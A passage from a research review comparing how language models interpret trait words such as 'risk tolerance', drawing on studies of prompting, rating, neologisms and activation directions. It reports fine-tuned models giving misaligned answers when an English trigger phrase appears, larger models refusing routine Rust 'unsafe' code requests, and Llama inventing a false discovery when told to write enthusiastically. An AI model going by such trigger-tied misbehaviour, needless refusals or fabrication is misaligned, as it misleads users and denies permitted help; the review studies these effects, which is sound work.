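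Raters also differ in what they consider harmful. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people with more exposure to online toxicity tended to rate the same material as more harmful, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to rate it as less harmful. A developer whose raters come mostly from one group could therefore produce a model that applies "harmful" or "reckless" differently from other models. Outsiders can seldom check this because, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), developers of major models have almost stopped reporting who their annotators are, or how they train them, since 2022.

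Even the same ratings can support more than one reading. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, write principles to explain the same set of human choices between replies. The two sets of principles differed substantially in content but predicted new choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. The researchers picked this pair of runs because the accuracies matched, so the result shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The models were also explaining the choices, not learning from them. A model that learns from these choices still faces the same ambiguity, and its pretraining may determine which principle it learns.

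Some parts of post-training push models towards the same reading of a trait word. Developers often use other models to rate replies, and those models agree on many traits. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared two model annotators' rankings of ten models on a range of traits and found a median correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.93 for repeated runs of a single annotator. The two annotators agreed closely about bold and italic text but much less about casual language, a vaguer trait. If several developers use the same rater, their models will tend to learn that rater's reading of a trait, including its quirks.

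Models' self-descriptions also become more alike. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found less variation in models' questionnaire scores after post-training than before, along with higher openness, agreeableness and self-regulation and lower neuroticism. Two models that both learn to sound agreeable may have learned the same meaning of "agreeable", or only the same way of presenting themselves.

### The developer's written description

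Developers write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, to guide a model's training. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to written principles. A shared document should bring models closer together, but only in cases that its wording settles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) examines what a developer has told a model to do by telling it to be "just", and recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on varied cases. These decisions would give two models less room to interpret the word differently.

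Models interpret such words differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether replies complied with each of 56 rules. Most of the models tended to read the rules broadly, but how broadly varied by model and by rule. For many rules, at least one model often disagreed with the rest.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this kind in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. Other versions of the requests favoured one value or the other. For the main analysis, the researchers gave over 300,000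 requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

To score disagreement, Zhang and colleagues first had Claude 4 Opus write a scale of possible answers for each scenario and value, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The model then matched each of the twelve replies to a point on the scale. The disagreement score for a scenario was

D = max(s₁, s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the first and second value. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high. In an invented example, six models at 2 and six at 5 on one value would just reach that threshold. In over 220,000 scenarios at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000 the divergence ran across most of the models. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary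 use.

Five OpenAI models trained to follow the same published specification still diverged sharply in many scenarios. Where the models disagreed most, three model judges decided by majority vote that all five had failed to clearly comply with the specification in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the specification. For instance, when a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, the instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with the safety rules.

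The judges' disagreements are the closest evidence of a difference in meaning, because all three read the same specification, request and reply. Of 5,000 replies, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 35.5 per cent. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-schooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. o3 judged the reply compliant because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet took the requirement of factual accuracy to cover omissions too, and judged that leaving out well-established theories breached it. In a second case, about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter and faulted the reply for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted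 the example as educational. Claude's higher overall rate suggests that the judges differed partly in strictness, but that alone would not explain why the stricter judge changed from case to case. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the principles.

The disagreement among the twelve models' replies is much weaker evidence that they mean different things by trait words. Two models may agree on what "honest" and "obedient" mean, but only one may put honesty first when the user wants a paragraph without caveats. Zhang and colleagues found differences in priorities across the high-disagreement scenarios. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth and OpenAI models efficiency. They suggest pretraining data, post-training data and specifications as possible sources of these differences,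 but don't separate their effects.

Some differences come from outside the model. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology because a separate safety filter blocked the request, so the refusal isn't evidence of how Opus interprets "dangerous". A word's meaning may explain another case, which involved the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is a technical term for code that bypasses some of the language's automatic checks. Several larger models refused a routine request for such code, while smaller ones recognised it as harmless. The larger models may have taken "unsafe" in its everyday sense, or their safety training may have made them refuse when the word appeared.

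If developers' descriptions shaped how models understand themselves, models' self-ratings should reflect the traits their developers stress. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as "obedient" and "rebellious". Two annotators counted the phrases in developers' public documents that matched each pair. For the twenty most frequent pairs, the researchers compared the self-ratings of eight models, one from each developer.

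The models' self-ratings only loosely matched the traits their developers emphasised. OpenAI emphasises obedience and a follower's role in its documents, and GPT-5.2 placed itself towards "follower". Anthropic emphasises kindness, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated itself as strongly kind. But so did Qwen and Llama models, although kindness was not among the three traits mentioned most in their developers' documents. DeepSeek mentions obedience in its documents, yet DeepSeek V3 placed itself further towards "rebellious" than most models did. Nearly all the models rated themselves as knowledgeable and competent, whatever their developers had emphasised.

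Three of the eight models gave ratings that were barely coherent. Prama and colleagues checked whether each model's ratings followed the pattern in people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, where reserved characters, for example, also tend to be subdued. The correlation was 0.10 for OLMo-2, 0.08 for Llama 4 and −0.03 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.76 or higher for the other five models. There is little point in comparing such incoherent ratings with a developer's document.

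Trait words were also ambiguous in the annotators' task. The annotators counted promises of open-source code and data from the developers of OLMo and DeepSeek as evidence for the pair "transparent" and "machiavellian". But publishing training data is a different kind of transparency from not scheming. A model could match its developer's documents on this pair by coincidence, without having learned from them.

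### The default persona as a yardstick

Calling someone cautious usually means they are more cautious than some standard, and a model may use its own default persona as that standard. In a hypothetical example, Model A normally adds a warning to 80 per cent of its medical answers and Model B to 20 per cent. Model A would then call an agent that adds a warning to half of its medical answers bold, while Model B would call it cautious.

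In the weighted scoring of the earlier invented example, subtracting a fixed default from each domain lowers every profile's total by the same amount, so models that did this would differ only in how they use the scale. The order of the profiles can change if a model counts only conduct beyond its default. Suppose Model A's defaults are 0.6 for health risks and 0.2 for financial ones, Model B's are the reverse, and both weight the domains equally. An agent whose risk levels match Model A's defaults scores zero with Model A but above zero with Model B, because it exceeds Model B's default for health. The scores are reversed for an agent that matches Model B's defaults, so the two models rank these agents in opposite orders. Nobody has shown that models rate in either of these ways.

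Models share much of their trait structure, but their default personas differ. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of three models in their default Assistant mode with directions for 240 traits. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" for Gemma 2 27B, "pensive" and "educational" for Qwen 3 32B, and "patient" and "diplomatic" for Llama 3.3 70B. Such lists can exaggerate small differences, but they suggest that "more diplomatic than usual" would be relative to a different baseline in each model.

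In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) made a wider comparison of defaults, testing 53 traits in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They used trait directions to steer each model towards each trait at increasing strengths, and a model judge scored the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and the strongest steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if the model started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it started below 70 and barely moved, or if the method gave no usable signal.

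| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic personality and style | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic work | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model refused to write the examples needed for "evil".

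The two models were almost identical on the clinician traits. The same six were natural in both, including empathy, trustworthiness and epistemic humility, and the models differed only in which trait was intractable. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 traits as desirable in a clinician, including all six natural ones. Both developers probably trained towards similar professional norms, which would also give the models a similar standard for judging a clinician "too directive" or "not empathetic enough".

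The two models differed greatly on generic traits such as assertive, optimistic and agreeable. Qwen3-8B expressed few of them strongly by default but could be steered towards the rest, while gpt-oss-20b expressed more of them by default and resisted steering towards more of them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's post-training gave its model stronger dispositions towards some traits and against others. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

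The labels are coarse and depend on the cutoff. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b started at 76 and gained 10.3 points, just over the limit for a natural trait, and changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabelled up to ten traits per model. The judge was also gpt-oss-20b, so its reading of each trait affected both columns of the table. Zeng and colleagues wrote a definition for every trait, such as "confidence, clarity, and decisiveness with minimal hedging" for "assertive". The results therefore show how well each model's default behaviour fits a supplied definition, but not what either model would take "assertive" to mean without one.

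## What a trait word changes when it is put in a prompt

A researcher can find out how a model interprets "assertive" by asking it for assertive text, without defining the word, and comparing the result with what it writes without that request. The difference is the word's operational semantics. Jones and colleagues built the thesaurus error detector, which makes this comparison for up to 210 words and phrases and identifies those whose effects would surprise people.

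### The thesaurus error detector

The method starts with 100 ethical questions, such as why it is okay for a company to test its products on animals. The model answers each question and then edits its answer to fit a word, for example to make it more enthusiastic. Next, the researchers go back to a plain prompt that asks for an edit but leaves out the word. They work out how probable the enthusiastic version would have been as a reply to the plain prompt, and which small change to that prompt would raise the probability fastest:

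e(w) = ∇ log p(o_w | x)

Here x is the plain prompt, o_w is the text the model wrote when its prompt contained the word w, and p is the probability of that text as a reply to x. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of fastest increase. The researchers calculate it with respect to the embedding of the word "Edit" in x (the list of numbers that represents the word at the model's input). Averaging the gradients over the 100 questions gives one list of numbers for each trait word, a rough estimate of what that word adds to a prompt.

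Two words counted as similar if their lists pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 for Mistral 7B or 0.98 for Llama 3 8B. They counted as dissimilar if the cosine similarity was below −0.1 for Mistral or −0.5 for Llama.

The method then compares the model's word similarities with human expectations. Jones and colleagues asked annotators questions such as whether they would expect a text to come out more existential if they told someone to make it clearer. Three people judged each of 1,260 pairs, and a pair counted only if all three agreed. The method predicts an unexpected side effect when the model treats two words as similar but people find the link surprising. It predicts an inadequate update, in which the word fails to produce some of the change people expect, when people expect a link but the model treats the words as dissimilar.

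Finally, the researchers test the predictions on new text. The model edits answers to 100 new ethical questions, or writes 100 blog posts, memos and similar texts, with and without the trait word in the prompt. GPT-4 then judges which version shows more of the second trait, or chooses neither. The table gives the average percentage of cases in which the prediction was correct. The figures in brackets are for pairs chosen from human expectations alone, without the gradients.

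| Prediction | Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected side effect | Editing | 71.0 (44.0) | 85.6 (43.2) |
| Unexpected side effect | Writing | 66.5 (36.6) | 79.7 (48.1) |
| Inadequate update | Editing | 30.4 (10.9) | 61.5 (14.1) |
| Inadequate update | Writing | 29.8 (6.6) | 28.0 (12.2) |

The gradients clearly help to find side effects. They are much less reliable for inadequate updates, and the two figures for Llama rest on only two and three pairs. In one failed prediction involving a word for risk, the gradients indicated that editing for "cautious" would not make Mistral's text more formal, but it did 85 per cent of the time.

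GPT-4 judged Llama's enthusiastic version more dishonest than the plain one in 97 of 100 pairs, the plain version more dishonest in two, and neither in one. GPT-4 was only comparing the versions, so this doesn't mean that 97 of the texts contained lies. In one article that was supposed to be about the James Webb Space Telescope's real findings, Llama announced that the telescope had just found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. Human annotators checked GPT-4's judgements on 200 examples from two other comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three annotators 84 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a single annotator.

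### The same words in two models

Jones and colleagues were looking for clashes between models and people, but their published results overlap enough to compare Mistral and Llama on some pairs. They give no Mistral figure for "enthusiastic" and "dishonest", so that pair can't be compared. "Humorous" is the best-covered word, and the table shows how often putting it in the prompt made the text more offensive, harassing or hateful. A range means that the same pair appears twice with different results.

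| Effect of "humorous" | Mistral, writing | Llama, writing | Mistral, editing | Llama, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More offensive | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| More harassing | 43–48 | 78 | 84–88 | 78 |
| More hateful | 24–25 | 44 | 79 | 62 |

Harassment seemed to be a bigger part of humour for Llama than for Mistral in the writing task, but the reverse was true in the editing task. Mistral's jokes about blog-post topics were fairly harmless, but its jokes about prison labour and other ethical questions were often cruel. A word's effect therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a single task isn't enough to establish a lasting difference in how two models interpret a word.

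The writing results also look more like a difference in strength than in meaning. In both Llama and Mistral, "humorous" made the text more offensive, cynical, arrogant and unpleasant at least 91 per cent of the time, but made it more hateful much less often. Mistral scored lower on harassment, where GPT-4 mostly chose neither version. Llama may have pushed the same kind of humour further.

The two thesauruses contain some odd entries. Llama's entry for "cynical" was closer to "investigative" than to "negative", and Mistral's entry for "historical" was close to "negative". But the gradients also produced false alarms, so such entries need to be tested on real output before they count as differences in meaning.

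Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. Calculating the gradients requires a model's weights, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. Anyone can still run the second half of the method by prompting a model with and without a word and having a judge compare the results. Later research with larger models has studied whether a model can report how a word affects it, and what else changes when a prompt describes someone's attitude to risk.

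### New words and machine-only synonyms

An ordinary word already has associations from past use, which makes it hard to tell whether a model describes the word's effect correctly. A newly invented word avoids this problem because the researcher decides what it does. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use this idea in neologism learning, which they proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

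Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained such words in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Each training prompt ended by using the new word to ask for a kind of answer, and was followed by a reply that showed the intended behaviour, such as flattery, refusal or brevity. For seven simple behaviours, the new words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and the training examples.

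The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of its new words. One of its suggestions for a word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they requested a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma named three ingredients and added "Repeat." Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect the model in ways people wouldn't expect.

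"Lack" also shortened replies in a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word. Its median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. This suggests that models can share readings of a word that people don't have. However, the evidence is one word in an informal experiment. Google developed both models, so the shared reading could come from something their training had in common, and a model from another developer might respond differently.

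Most of the synonyms worked less well. On average, Gemma's first synonym for a new word closed only 25 per cent of the gap, and its best one closed 39 per cent. Some had almost no effect. For one new word, which made Gemma overuse "like", Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none closed more than 5 per cent of the gap. Training had started from the embedding of "single", so these synonyms probably reflected the word's starting point instead of the effect it had after training.

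Longer descriptions were more accurate. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve open questions about each word, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into an instruction. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap. Some of that success may be due to Gemini, which had access to the style of Gemma's answers as well as their content.

Invented words can also show how training changes the effect of ordinary English. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on reckless advice about extreme sports. In one version, every reckless example came with the English instruction "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." In another, a new word that the model had learned to associate with recklessness replaced the instruction. They aimed to tie the reckless behaviour to the instruction or the new word, so that the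 fine-tuned model would seldom show it when neither was present.

This worked about equally well in both versions, which gave similarly little dangerous advice when nobody asked for it. But when a user typed the English instruction and then asked unrelated questions, 32 per cent of answers from the English-labelled version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B were misaligned, compared with 0.1 per cent from the version with the new word. The English phrase still triggered misaligned answers in models trained with the same harmless examples as the new-word version, so a difference in those examples doesn't explain the gap.

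The two models behave similarly in everyday use, at least on this measure, but respond very differently to the same sentence about danger. The result doesn't hold for every trait, since English instructions still brought out sycophancy and harassment after training with a new word. Africa and Holmes also didn't ask the models to describe how reckless they were.

### How far risk prompts move different models

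Wang and colleagues, in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six models a 13-item investor questionnaire under neutral, "cautious" and "aggressive" prompts, with five wordings of each. One cautious prompt asked the model to play a "risk-averse investor planning for retirement", and one aggressive prompt described a young trader who accepts high risk for high rewards. Scores from 13, the minimum, to 18 count as low risk tolerance, and scores of 33 or more count as high.

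| Model | Neutral | Aggressive | Cautious | Aggressive minus cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 9.9 |

All six models moved in the expected directions, but the gap between their scores under the two prompts ranged from 8 to 29 points. The two "Instruct" models, which were trained to follow instructions, moved furthest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct moved nearly three times as far as Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. The Instruct version may just be better at playing a part, so its larger shift doesn't show that "cautious" has a stronger meaning for it. The prompts also describe whole characters,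 some without using a trait word, so the scores reflect what a model associates with retirees and traders as well as with caution.

Such prompts are hard to adjust precisely. Wang and colleagues tried to give the models a specific attitude to risk by showing them up to 40 sample choices that followed a chosen utility function. Adding more examples did not bring the models' choices on new lotteries closer to that function.

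Instructions for neighbouring levels of risk tolerance may produce nearly the same output. In *AlphaAgents*, Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025) at the investment company BlackRock built stock-picking agents from GPT-4o. An agent with risk-averse instructions recommended selling one company's shares because the price was volatile, while the same agent with risk-neutral instructions recommended buying. Risk-seeking instructions gave output nearly indistinguishable from the risk-neutral output, and the researchers dropped the risk-seeking condition from the evaluation. They report no figures for this comparison. GPT-4o may treat "risk-neutral" and "risk-seeking" as near-synonyms when it analyses shares, or the task may have hidden the difference, since an agent that already recommends buying can't make a bolder recommendation.

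Even a precise economic definition of risk tolerance can affect decisions that shouldn't depend on it. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them should bid exactly that amount, whatever their attitude to risk. The risk-averse prompt said only that the model would pay no more than $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, yet average underbidding grew from 2.67 to 4.71. The risk-seeking prompt changed the $4 to $6. Claude 3.5 Haiku then overbid by 8.40 on average, while the other models changed much less. The models seem to have treated a statement about one gamble as advice to bid low or high in general.

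A risk prompt can also change what a model responds to. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), models played companies in a race to develop AI. "Unsafe" moves are faster, but they raise the chance that the winner loses everything. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, companies in the lead made unsafe moves 20 per cent of the time without a risk prompt, 6 per cent with the two most cautious prompts and 63 per cent with the two boldest.

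Without a risk prompt, companies in last place made unsafe moves more often than the leaders (33 per cent of the time), much as people tend to take more risks when they fall behind. With the boldest prompts, the leaders made unsafe moves more often than the companies in last place, which did so 50 per cent of the time. So the prompts did more than shift GPT-5-nano along a single scale from cautious to bold. Pham and colleagues treat the prompts as experimental conditions and don't infer a stable attitude to risk from the results.

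### What else a risk description changes

If "risk-seeking" had a narrow meaning for a model, the phrase would change only choices about risk. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, tested this by describing a user to a model and asking what the user would choose. Some questions were about risk, such as whether to take a sales region with variable or stable sales, and others were unrelated to it, such as whether to use a phone case in vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

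Changing the description of the user from risk-averse to risk-seeking also changed such unrelated choices, in eight commercial models and five open ones. These changes could be reasonable guesses about a stranger's tastes, so Ren and colleagues added a sentence saying that the user had no preference about colour, or whatever else the unrelated question concerned. On 160 such questions, which also covered attitudes to time, the description still shifted the open models' answers by more than 15 percentage points in 51 to 81 per cent of cases. When the prompt stated a definite preference instead, the shifts almost disappeared.

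In some models, saying that the user liked muted colours also reduced the number of risky choices. In another test, the user had to choose between two funds, and a note said that the brochure colours were random. Risk-seeking and risk-averse users differed by 95 percentage points in how often they chose the riskier fund when it had the vivid brochure, and by 69.5 points when it had the muted one.

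The models differed most over red and blue. Ren and colleagues matched the two colours for saturation, so neither was more vivid. The risk description shifted the choice on more than four-fifths of 40 questions for Gemma-2-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, but on almost none for OLMo-2-32B and Qwen3-32B. This is some of the clearest evidence that the same description of risk has different associations in different models. It would be more informative if the test ensured that the models were equally prone to changing their answers in general.

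### Whether the instruction and the self-description use the same meaning

Rating its own risk tolerance is a different task for a model from following an instruction to be risk-tolerant. The term could still have the same meaning in both, and the invented words give some reason to think so. Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to produce wrong answers in response to one of these words, which the training prompts only ever used to ask for a reply. When they later asked Gemma what such replies were like, it wrote that they showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt." Gemma could evidently describe something it had learned only as an instruction. The invented word for overusing "like" is a counterexample, since it worked almost perfectly as an instruction while Gemma's synonyms for it were useless.

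When a prompt contains an ordinary trait word, many of its effects on the text are probably not part of the word's meaning. Llama's enthusiastic articles were more dishonest than its plain ones, but this doesn't show that Llama counts lying as a form of enthusiasm. A small model told to sound excited about a telescope will add exciting claims, and some of them will be false. The instruction was also to write "maximally" enthusiastic text, which invites exaggeration. People mean something milder when they call a colleague enthusiastic, and a model may too when it describes itself.

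Ren and colleagues found a similar split between what a model reports and what it chooses. They asked the five open models either which preference the prompt stated or what the user would pick. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model reported the user's neutrality with at least 90 per cent accuracy, but the description of the user's attitude to risk or time still shifted its choice. When the researchers blocked the models' access to that description while they compared the options, the shifts shrank by 72 to 88 per cent and the reports stayed accurate. The reports were about a user described in the prompt, not the model itself, but the results show that a model can report a trait correctly without choosing accordingly.

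A direct test would use one trait word in several ways with the same models. Africa and Holmes already have suitable questions, because they taught models their new words by asking them to show the trait, to recognise it in a text, and to say which of two texts had more of it. They trained these uses together, so we can't tell from their results whether a meaning learned in one use carries over to another. A test with an ordinary word would need no training.

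Suppose that Model A takes more gambles when told to be "risk-tolerant" but keeps its medical warnings, while Model B takes no more gambles but drops the warnings. If each model uses the word in the same sense when it rates others, A should rate a gambler who is careful about health as more risk-tolerant than a cautious saver who ignores medical advice, and B should do the opposite. A's self-rating should likewise depend mainly on how it behaves with money, and B's on how it answers medical questions. If a model's ratings of others fit this pattern but its self-ratings don't, self-presentation or poor access to its own tendencies would explain the mismatch better than the word's meaning would.

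## Comparing the internal representation of traits across models

Prompting tests and ratings rely on what a model writes. Researchers who have a model's weights can also compare its activations for different traits. If the activations for "risk tolerance" were close to those for "careless" in one model but far from them in another, the two models would probably mean different things by the phrase. This comparison doesn't depend on how either model uses a rating scale, and it depends less than a self-rating does on how the model presents itself.

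### What goes into a trait direction

A trait direction depends partly on which opposite the researcher chooses for the trait. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 concepts in six open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They treat each direction as representing a pair of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness. Pairing "risk-tolerant" with "risk-averse", "prudent" or "anxious" would probably give a somewhat different direction each time.

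The meaning of a trait direction also depends on the activations used to derive it. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derived three risk directions for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, two from the model's responses to gambles and the third from its activations for risk-related and safety-related words. The first two start from the economist's sense of risk, while the third could cover anything in the word lists.

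A direction also needs more examples to be stable enough for comparison than it needs to detect a trait well. Scherbakov and colleagues used 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, written by two other models in five languages and ten genres. With only 8 stories per side, a direction could pick the right story out of a new pair 81 to 93 per cent of the time, but two directions built from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per side and reached 0.99 with 500.

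### Why two models' directions can't be compared number by number

At each layer, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini produces a list of 3,072 activations, Qwen2.5-7B one of 3,584 and Llama-3.1-8B one of 4,096. Because the lists differ in length, one cannot be subtracted from another. Subtraction would mean little even if the lengths matched, because the first number in one model's list has no fixed relation to the first number in another's.

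Suppose, as an invented two-dimensional example, that the direction for "bold" is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in another, while the direction for "curious" is (0.6, 0.8) in the first and (−0.8, 0.6) in the second. The two "bold" directions have a cosine similarity of 0, as if they were unrelated. But the second model's space is the first one's rotated by 90 degrees, and "bold" and "curious" have a cosine similarity of 0.6 within each model.

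*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) compared models another way, by checking whether their directions give the same texts similar scores. Cadile defined empathy as willingness to abandon a requested task to help someone in need. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about situations such as seeing someone harassed while collecting coins in a game. Each pair had one text that put human wellbeing first and one that put efficiency first. Cadile used 35 pairs to build a direction in each of three models and the other 15 to test it.

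Within each model, the direction at the best layer separated empathic from non-empathic test texts almost perfectly. Phi-3's and Qwen's directions ranked every empathic text above every non-empathic one. The direction for Dolphin, a Llama-based model trained to drop its safety guardrails, ranked the empathic text higher in 99.6 per cent of pairs. But when all three models processed twelve new replies written by Phi-3, the scores from Phi-3's direction correlated at −0.06 with those from Qwen's and at 0.18 with those from Dolphin's.

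Cadile attributes this to the models' different internal coordinates. That explains why a direction can't be moved from one model to another, but not why the correlations are low, because each model's direction scored the texts using that model's own activations. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperatures, for example, are different numbers but correlate perfectly.

The directions may have measured different features of the texts. Phi-3's direction gave all twelve replies negative scores, including the most empathic. Cadile suggests that it measured a lack of focus on the task instead of empathy, which is plausible because the training texts contrasted empathy with efficiency. The low correlations could also be noise, since with twelve texts the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5 for Qwen and from about −0.4 to 0.7 for Dolphin. The directions may also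 have been unstable, since Scherbakov and colleagues' directions varied a lot when they used few stories. Near-perfect detection in two models therefore doesn't guarantee that they will score new texts alike, but the study is too small to show that the models represent empathy differently.

### Comparing a trait's relations to other traits

Cadile recommends either learning a transformation from one model's space to the other's or comparing relative geometry, such as the angles between directions. Comparing geometry is simpler because the similarity between "bold" and "curious" inside one model is a single number, however long that model's lists are, and a researcher can compare it with the similarity between the same two traits inside another model.

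In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used this idea to compare a model with people. Their human data came from an online quiz in which volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. They used 77 million ratings to calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlated across 2,000 characters. If people tend to rate brave characters as stubborn too, those two traits are close together in the human data.

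To find how a model represents each scale internally, Geng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten scenarios that people at the scale's two ends would handle differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then described what it would do in each scenario, playing a character from one end or the other. For "cunning", for example, they told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Each end had five characters, with three replies per scenario, for up to 150 replies. GPT-4.1-mini placed each reply on the scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only the clear cases, below 30 or above 70. They built usable directions for 385 scales from Qwen's activations at layer 20.

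The next step was to correlate every direction with every other:

M_ij = corr(v_i, v_j)

Here v_i and v_j are the directions for two scales, and M is a 385 × 385 table. Each row is one trait's profile, which lists how similar that trait is to all the others. The human table has the same rows and columns, so the two can be compared entry by entry, even though M comes from activations and the human table comes from ratings. The two tables correlated at 0.77 across all 73,920 pairs of scales.

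An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because each trait appears in 384 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. The Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling the trait labels of one table, so that the row for "brave" might now be labeled "tidy", and recalculating the correlation. Geng and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The shuffled correlations clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004, and none came near 0.77.

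The correlation fell only to 0.71 when Geng and colleagues removed pairs of traits that people treat as nearly interchangeable, so the agreement did not come mostly from near-synonyms. The model's directions also varied mainly along two broad axes, intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of one another.

The directions also tracked traits in other texts, though less reliably. Geng and colleagues took quotations from 256 characters they hadn't used in the prompts, ran them through the model and scored them on every scale. For the typical character, these scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.33. In one failure, Little John's blunt lines in *Robin Hood* scored as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. A direction for "bold" might likewise respond to confident talk more than to risky acts.

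### Applying the method to two models

Geng and colleagues tested one model, so their results don't show whether other models organise traits in the same way. If two models' tables each correlated with the human table at 0.77, they could correlate with each other at as little as 0.19. A researcher could compare two models directly by repeating the model part of the procedure on the second model, with the same scales, scenarios and prompts, and using its table in place of the human one. The Mantel test would then show whether the two models organise traits alike overall. For "risk tolerance" specifically, the researcher would compare that trait's row in the two tables.

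Suppose, in an invented example, that the row contains only four other traits.

| Similarity of "risk tolerance" to | Model A | Model B | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| careless | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| curious | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| prudent | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

The two profiles correlate at about 0.64, almost entirely because both models place "prudent" opposite risk tolerance. Without "prudent", the correlation is −0.65. The models disagree mainly about "careless", and without that trait the remaining three similarities correlate at almost exactly 1.

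Model A seems to represent risk tolerance as a kind of boldness largely unrelated to carelessness, while Model B represents it mostly as carelessness. A might therefore apply the phrase to an investor who studies the odds and then bets heavily, and B to someone who deletes files without checking them.

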